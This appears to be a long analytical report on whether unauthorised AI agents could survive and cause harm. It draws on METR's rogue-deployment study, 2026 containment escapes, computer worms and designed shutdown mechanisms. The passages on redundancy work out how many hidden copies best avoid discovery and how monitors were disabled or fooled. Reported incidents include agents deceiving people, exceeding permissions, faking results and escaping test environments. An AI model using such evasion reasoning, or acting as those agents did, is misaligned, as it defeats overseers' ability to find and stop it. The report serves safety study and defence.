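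Rapid growth in robot production could make up for low initial numbers much more easily than for poor durability. Suppose factories make 80,000 robots this year and double production every year, and an AI needs 20 million. If the robots last, it would have enough after eight years. If each one lasts only a week, it would take about 15 years, and factories would have to make 1.3 billion robots in the final year. Even the eight-year figure holds only if one robot can replace one worker, which today's humanoids can't do.

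Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will find it profitable to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for their many less profitable suppliers.

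Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow. He assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, which he says does not exist yet. He uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another, and adds robots and computer chips as products that the economy can make for itself. Output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything it made, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

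Getting started would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. In Binder's model, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year over a similar period.

Energy could also limit growth later. A reader of Forethought's *The industrial explosion* objected that the paper underestimates how long a solar-powered factory would take to copy itself. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, even a factory that uses all its electricity to make panels would need at least about eight months to double its electricity supply. Binder himself expects an economy that gives up fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double.

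An AI economy could become enormous while still depending on people, so these growth rates do not show when people would become dispensable. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. But that larger economy would still stop if those people stopped working. Lee expects this division of labour to last, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person carrying parts to them or repairing them.

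### Stopping an AI now and limiting it later

Operators can stop an AI within seconds by cutting its electricity if they know which machines it runs on, control all of them and are willing to switch them off. OpenAI did not meet the first condition in July, when it overlooked one version of the model it was trying to stop. An AI's need for new chips would not help in an emergency, because the existing ones could keep working for years.

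*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that relies on a few data centres is exposed to power cuts, sabotage and airstrikes. It also argues that if the AI tried to escape this dependence by building conventional robotic infrastructure, people would see the construction and attack it before it was complete.

That is plausible if the AI builds the infrastructure for itself in open defiance of people, but much less likely if companies build it for profit and believe they control it. Ngo expects this kind of automation to happen by default. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because a country that allowed the robots would become far richer than one that did not. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe would still exist, but governments might let the automation continue past each one.

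Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre where machines do all the repairs and the only supplies are discarded consumer electronics, which he called a huge warning sign. Meta's supervised robots are still far from that. Most progress will probably be harder to interpret. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable.

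Cotra would like researchers to map how many people each stage of AI production needs and to track the total over time. Whether the total is a million or a thousand matters a great deal, because she thinks that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

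## Redundancy against concealment: how long unauthorised agents survive

An unauthorised AI agent can survive without its own power station or chip factory if it can run unnoticed on other people's machines. Extra copies protect it against crashes, but each one also gives people another chance to find the agent, because every copy uses computing power that somebody pays for, needs an account to run under, and leaves entries in logs and bills.

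### When extra copies lower the chance of survival

Suppose that in a given month each copy has a chance *c* of stopping for good because of an ordinary fault, and a chance *d* of discovery. What happens to one copy doesn't affect the others, except that a discovery leads to an investigation, which exposes all the other copies with probability *x*. The group survives if at least one copy is still running, undiscovered, at the end of the month. With *n* copies, the chance of that is:

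(1 − *x*)(1 − (*c* + *d*)^*n*) + *x*((1 − *d*)^*n* − *c*^*n*)

The first half covers cases where an investigation of one copy would not expose the other copies, so the group survives unless every copy crashes or gets caught. The second half covers cases where it would, so the group survives only if nobody finds any copy and at least one doesn't crash.

In the earlier example, an agent without protection failed 40% of the time. If *c* is 40% and *d* is 5%, the group's chances are:

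| Copies | A discovery never exposes the rest | It does half the time | It always does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 68% | 36% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 54% | 8% |

If a discovery always exposes the rest, three copies are best, ten are barely better than one, and 20 are much worse.

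A second copy improves the group's chances only if *c* is greater than (2*x* − 1)*d*. If discovering one copy always exposes the rest, a copy must be more likely to crash than to get caught for a second one to help. If discovering one copy exposes the rest no more than half the time, a second copy always helps.

Fragility therefore makes an agent easier to find, because a fragile agent needs spare copies. Suppose a later agent stops for good only 1% of the time. A single copy would survive the month 94% of the time and a pair only 90%, so the more reliable agent does better without a spare, and investigators have less to find.

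Running more copies also brings the first discovery sooner. If a single copy would run for 100 days on average before anyone noticed it, the first discovery would come after an average of ten days with ten copies and about three and a half hours with 700. But dividing a fixed amount of work among more copies doesn't change the chance of finishing unnoticed. One copy working for 100 days and 100 copies working for one day both give people 100 copy-days to notice something, and both finish unnoticed about 37% of the time.

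Real copies are less independent than this. A new monitoring rule that detects one copy may detect them all, which is a common-cause failure even if nothing links the copies. Copies that share notes or hand over work also leave records of their messages. This coordination helps them survive crashes, but it makes it more likely that finding one copy will expose the rest.

### METR's study of four AI companies

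The most detailed evidence on this trade-off comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It investigated whether agents working inside AI companies could start one and make it robust.

Robustness here means surviving people's efforts to find and stop the agents, rather than crashes. The two tests in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) are whether agents could hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and whether the deployment could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

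Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the text of their reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It then considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment.

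When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), they could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, run other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. But their attempts to disguise what they were doing sometimes drew more attention to it. David Rein, a METR researcher, collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling which were which.

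Agents were also bad at making money, which they would need to rent machines outside the company. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment in 2026 was therefore something fairly mundane, such as finishing a task. 80,000 Hours points out that agents usually work under a limit on computing power, so an agent might take more to complete its task.

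Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model would, to test what opportunity such a model would have. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. He found that an agent might be able to run about one copy of a leading model unnoticed. Doing much with that copy would require many actions, and Rein estimated that Anthropic would then catch the agent within days, or weeks at most.

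Suppose discovery takes ten days on average and the hazard rate is constant. One copy would then have a 5% chance of lasting 30 days. If there were three copies and finding any one ended the deployment, the chance would be about 0.01%.

A company is also well placed to trace one copy to the others, because it holds the transcripts, the billing records and the logs of its cloud machines. 80,000 Hours notes that all of these would have to be consistent with one another under investigation. In the model above, *x* would be close to 1 at a company that investigates properly, so spare copies would be of little use to an agent that was already reliable.

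METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments' plausible robustness "to increase substantially in the coming months".

The study was a limited check on the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and all could redact non-public information. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher testing its monitoring from inside, so the estimate of days or weeks may not hold for the other companies.

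### The forecast since May

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report appears to have followed by early December. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access like an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, rather than rogue deployments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

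In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists the possibility that it is wrong about this among the limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's document and did not run new tests of the models' capabilities.

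The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November fits METR's forecast but doesn't confirm it. They tested skills relevant to AI research, and an agent can become much better at those without becoming better at hiding.

Agents may also become harder to find because monitoring gets worse. METR's relatively reassuring finding depended on models doing their hard thinking in language that monitors can read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At a US Senate hearing in September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI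 Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026), referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable.

Weaker monitoring would make redundancy more useful to an agent. In the model above, each copy has a 40% chance of crashing, and discovering one copy always exposes the rest. Cutting each copy's chance of discovery from 5% to 1% raises the best number of copies from three to five, and the group's chance of surviving the month from 79% to 94%.

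### How long people took to notice

Besides the July incident at OpenAI, two cases from 2026 show how much discovery times vary. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. An agent's attempt to get round a network restriction had set off the first alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

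In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system, and Anthropic took months to find the incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR and found the January incident in it, bringing the total to four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

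None of these agents had set up a lasting deployment, so the cases don't show how long one would survive. They suggest that keeping records isn't enough if nobody examines them. Anthropic had the January transcript for about seven months before anyone recognised what it contained.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because an agent that nobody has found doesn't appear in any count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. At the Senate hearing, Democratic senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents. An estimate of survival time based on reported cases would probably be too short.

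*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from three US agencies, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. These practices could shorten the time between finding one copy of a rogue agent and finding the rest.

### Whether these agents were "rogue"

Some critics object to the word "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures important issues. The four incidents at Anthropic support this criticism. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent that attacks a real system then may simply be carrying out its assigned task in the wrong place. Calling it rogue draws attention to its supposed rebellion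 and away from the people who set up the test.

The criticism fits some cases better than others. In AISI's incident, one agent created several fake identities and used them to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. Nobody had authorised that, even if the agent was only trying to solve its assigned challenge. Techdirt takes these incidents seriously but objects to how people describe them.

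METR's definition of a rogue deployment largely avoids the problem, because it depends on what people know and permit rather than on the agent's motive. An agent that secretly starts a second copy of itself to finish an assigned task on time would qualify. This definition is more useful for estimating survival, since an investigator has to find the copy whatever its motive.

### What two computer worms show

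Self-copying programs are much older than AI agents. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. He meant it to use little computing time and attract no attention. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven when the check came back positive.

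This insurance led to the worm's discovery because Morris had underestimated how many times the worm would check each machine for an existing copy, according to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991. After 70 checks that found a copy, a machine would end up with about ten extra copies. Computers across the early internet slowed down or crashed, and administrators soon began to remove the worm.

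Conficker, a worm that started spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, lasted far longer. Within months, Microsoft, security companies and internet authorities had formed a group to fight it. The group took control of internet addresses that infected machines would have contacted for instructions, which largely cut the worm off from its makers but left it on the machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned them.

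Defenders knew how to recognise Conficker, but copies survived because they were on machines with many different owners, and each owner had to clean up separately. An AI company that finds unauthorised agents on its own machines does not have this problem, but it would if the agents had spread to other organisations.

The surviving copies of Conficker were of little use to its makers because they could no longer receive instructions. A copy of a misaligned agent in the same position would be more dangerous, because it would still have its goal and could keep choosing its own actions.

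AI agents can already copy a model to other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report success in up to 81% of attempts, although the agents were explicitly told to copy, and the target machines were vulnerable and, according to Live in the Future, had no intrusion prevention. But Black, Stickland and colleagues, who designed the RepliBench tests, treat getting a model onto new hardware and keeping it running there for long periods as separate abilities.

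The comparison with worms fails mainly because of hardware. Conficker was smaller than a typical digital photograph, could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer, and could survive for years on neglected machines. The weights of a model as large as Beam would take more than an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second, and an ordinary office computer couldn't run them. Servers that can run such a model are scarce and expensive, so their owners rarely neglect them and have good reason to track who is using them.

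Smaller models weaken this limit. One model that Air and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single data-centre GPU. As small models become more capable, more machines will be able to run a dangerous one. AI companies have plenty of suitable hardware, but their monitors and records make a hidden copy easier to find. An agent that rents servers elsewhere has to keep paying for every copy, and any copy that isn't paid for will stop running even if nobody discovers it.

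## Harm before failure, early failures and stops built in on purpose

Even if a fragile agent is certain to break down eventually, it can do harm before then. An agent that runs unnoticed for only a few days may still have time to carry out its plan.

Suppose an agent can't save its progress and crashes at random once every 10 hours on average. Its chance of finishing a task of *T* hours is e^(−*T*/10), so it completes a harmful 24-hour task only 9% of the time. But if 50 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91^50, or about 99%.

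| Length of the harmful task | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10 hours | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 24 hours | 9% | 99% |
| 48 hours | 0.8% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.2% |

A single agent could also restart after each crash, and would finish the 24-hour task after about 100 hours on average. Starting over helps little with tasks much longer than the time between crashes, but an agent that saves its work can complete those too.

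These figures assume that bad luck causes the failures. If the task is beyond the agent's ability, 50 attempts are no better than one.

They also assume that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. Suppose the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it for good. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting it stopped, it succeeds 91% of the time. If that chance is 10%, it succeeds half the time, and if it is 50%, it succeeds 17% of the time. Fragility gives people opportunities to notice the agent, and how much it protects them depends on whether they use those opportunities.

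AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one such action in 50 independent runs is about 99%. An unsanctioned action need not cause serious harm, but a rare event becomes likely when developers run many agents. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five further cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents escaped test environments and reached real organisations' systems.

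### When the breakdown is the harm

An agent's crash protects people only if they are no worse off when it stops. They are no worse off when an agent trying to rob a bank crashes, but they can be harmed when the agent provides a service they need. Suppose an AI system dispatches ambulances in a city with 500 emergency calls a day. If it crashes every ten hours on average and takes six minutes to restart, it is down about 1% of the time, and about five callers a day get no answer.

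A system can also do harm if it keeps running but acts wrongly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, it repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners in response to faulty sensor data, and both crashed. Boeing had let the software rely on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor was enough to trigger it.

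If a misaligned system ran the ambulances, its operators would have a strong reason to restart it whenever it crashed and to hesitate before switching it off.

### The doomed rock climber

Some philosophers argue that when failure is certain, it is better for it to come early. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her.

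They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached at that first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people should not provide AI safety measures. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments from the argument, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous.

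The climbing analogy is meant for safety measures, but chalk is more like ordinary reliability work. Chalk helps a climber get higher without making a fall less dangerous. Similarly, a checkpoint lets an agent get further without making its goal any safer. The argument therefore seems to favour leaving agents fragile, but developers can restart a crashed agent with all its abilities intact, whereas a climber who falls is back on the ground, perhaps with a broken ankle.

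To reduce total damage, an early failure also has to make later failures less likely. Suppose AI would first fail when it could do 8 units of damage, and a safety measure would delay the first failure until it could do 32. If development continues after the early failure, the later one may happen anyway, for a total of 40. The early failure lowers expected damage only if it has more than a 25% chance (8 divided by 32) of preventing the later one.

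Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack will be larger, but you should obviously still save it. They reply that nobody can be sure a later AI disaster is inevitable, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how people respond to an early disaster.

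### Other objections and the authors' replies

The first premise does not follow from safety measures being imperfect. A constant 0.1% annual risk would leave a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years. But if the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. Someone who believes safety can improve this quickly can reject the premise.

Cappelen and colleagues call this view optimism and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, whereas powerful systems can do damage almost at random. And if AI helps with safety while also becoming more dangerous, the danger will sometimes get ahead of the safety measures. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not establish that a failure killing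 10,000 people is certain.

Another objection is that people learn from failures. The paper replies that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This holds only if each climb is a separate event. If what developers learn from one failure makes the next less likely or less damaging, the climbs have to be judged together. The paper considers it naive to think that only a severe failure would end all climbing, but concedes that it has no conclusive argument against that view.

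Another option is to reduce the damage a failure causes, for example by limiting what a failing system can reach. They respond that such measures rely on the same fallible people and may change the timing of failures. If some failures come earlier and others later, the extra damage from the later ones can outweigh the damage avoided by the earlier ones. But they accept that some measures make failures both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to a rock face, for example, would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so they might be worth providing even if she climbed higher.

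In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that it overlooks pausing or halting development, which they consider the central safety measure under discussion. The third premise is false for a pause that holds, because such a pause does not take the climber higher. The argument is more convincing against measures that developers treat as permission to continue.

### Accidents that might persuade people to stop

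*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses more fully the idea that early accidents could stop AI from becoming more capable. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the necessary research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

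Accidents matter mainly because they can lead to a ban. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near-accident to push for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

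They think an accident would help only if it were large, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to blame on an easily corrected mistake. Large accidents are more likely to persuade people than small ones, but less likely to happen. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but people still use cars even though they kill over a million people a year.

Competition may also keep developers from slowing down after an early accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. Making the disaster worse doesn't change how much a competitor gains by leading rather than following, so each has the same reason to try to lead. If each also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning could speed up the race. In this model, an accident slows the race only if it changes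 the gain from leading, for example by prompting governments to make developers pay for the damage.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that some risks give no useful warning. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. This weakened the system, but while banks could still borrow from one another, no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules. AI could weaken interconnected institutions in the same way. She recommends testing their resilience directly, as central banks now do with stress tests.

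She also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims merely as a means of helping others. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they support neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to act if one occurs.

### How developers and governments responded in 2026

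None of the known 2026 incidents came close to causing 10,000 deaths, so they cannot test the climbing argument directly, but they do show how people reacted to smaller failures.

On 18 August, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reducing the pace of model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The July attack was part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework.

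According to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had escaped again, reaching the public internet despite the new precautions. It paused training of its latest models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. The same article reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about a breach of the country's national health-care system until 84 days after it happened.

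The pause lasted about a month. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. This fits the climbing argument quite well, since better containment allowed the company to go on training more powerful models. It also supports the objection that people learn from failure, because OpenAI changed how it tests and contains its models. Nobody yet knows whether containment has improved faster than the models' ability to escape.

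Governments did less to slow development. In July, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. The Senate hearing and the US agencies' voluntary practices came later, and neither stopped anyone from training a model.

The incidents were probably too small, and too easy to explain as correctable mistakes, to lead to a ban. Chen attributed the known escapes to a few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He may be right, but such an explanation makes a ban less likely.

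Surviving small failures can even make people less careful. Barkett and colleagues describe how NASA's engineers saw damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters for years before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. Each flight that returned safely made the next launch easier to approve. The researchers warn that AI developers may likewise come to treat uneventful releases as proof of safety. They chose well-documented disasters to study, so their cases illustrate how the process works but not how often it ends badly.

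### Designing a system to stop

Instead of waiting for an agent to break down, people can also build in a stop, such as a permission that expires unless someone renews it. If an agent's access to a server lasts an hour, a 24-hour task requires 23 renewals. If the review at each renewal has an independent 20% chance of detecting a problem, the agent passes all 23 about 0.6% of the time. The extra reviews don't help if the reviewers would miss the problem every time.

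A fail-safe default puts a system in a harmless state when something fails or no instruction arrives. For example, electricity holds a lift's brakes open, so a power cut closes them. An agent's computer could likewise stop whenever it loses contact with its monitoring program.

The same principle could apply to chips. A chip could require a dated, digitally signed licence and stop running large AI models when the licence expired. It would need a way to check the signature and a clock or counter that its owner could not reset. Cappelen and colleagues consider proposals for monitoring AI chips promising because regulators could restrict how people use the chips anywhere in the world. These chips are scarce and hard to make, so such rules are easier to enforce than rules about software.

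OpenAI has introduced some deliberate stops. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its models without internet access and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. Under that requirement, a run would stop by default if the company could not show that it was safe.

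### Why a designed stop can be tested

Engineers can test a designed stop without releasing a dangerous agent, by running a harmless program, triggering the stop and checking that the computer shuts down. If 300 realistic and independent tests produce no failures, engineers can be about 95% confident that the stop fails less than 1% of the time. Unlike a test of a model's abilities, a test of a power switch does not depend on the model's cooperation. The switch also works as well on a capable model as on a weak one, so long as the model cannot reach it or influence the people who use it.

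Because of those conditions, a stop should be separate from the system it controls. It needs its own computer and passwords, and preferably staff whose work does not depend on keeping the agent running. A second stop can then still work if the first fails, as long as the same cause would not disable both. OpenAI similarly concluded from the July incident that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another.

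Ordinary tests of a built-in stop are not enough if an agent may attack it. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new containment. OpenAI reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The company could then strengthen its defences, but it would have to repeat the exercise as models improve.

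### How a designed stop can fail

People might switch off a built-in stop. OpenAI disabled some safeguards during the July tests so the results would show what its models could really do. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

A stop can also come too late. A 35-second shutdown helps only once someone orders it, and in July OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack until a week after Hugging Face had cut it off. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened security quickly after the summer's incidents but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

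A failed safety device may not look broken. Barkett and colleagues describe how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with a relief valve that stuck open, while confusing instrument readings kept the operators from understanding what was happening. An AI system's operators need separate evidence that a stop has worked, such as a meter showing that the servers are no longer drawing power.

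Stops that trigger too easily cause other problems. If the service that renews permissions is down 0.1% of the time, everything that depends on it loses nearly nine hours a year. That is acceptable for a research agent but dangerous for the ambulance system, which would need people or simpler software to take over. Operators who see frequent false alarms would also be tempted to approve renewals automatically, and renewals would then no longer give anyone a reason to check what the agent is doing.

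Hardware authorisation also has gaps. Chips already in use without a licence check could keep working for years, and some capable models can run on a single processor. An agent that stole the key used to sign licences could issue its own. Whoever controlled the key could also shut down other people's computers, so companies and governments might refuse to buy the chips.

The organisation that tests a stop may want it to pass. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI, where developers define, run and enforce the evaluations meant to constrain their own releases. They recommend outside evaluators who don't depend on developers for funding or access and can publish what they find.
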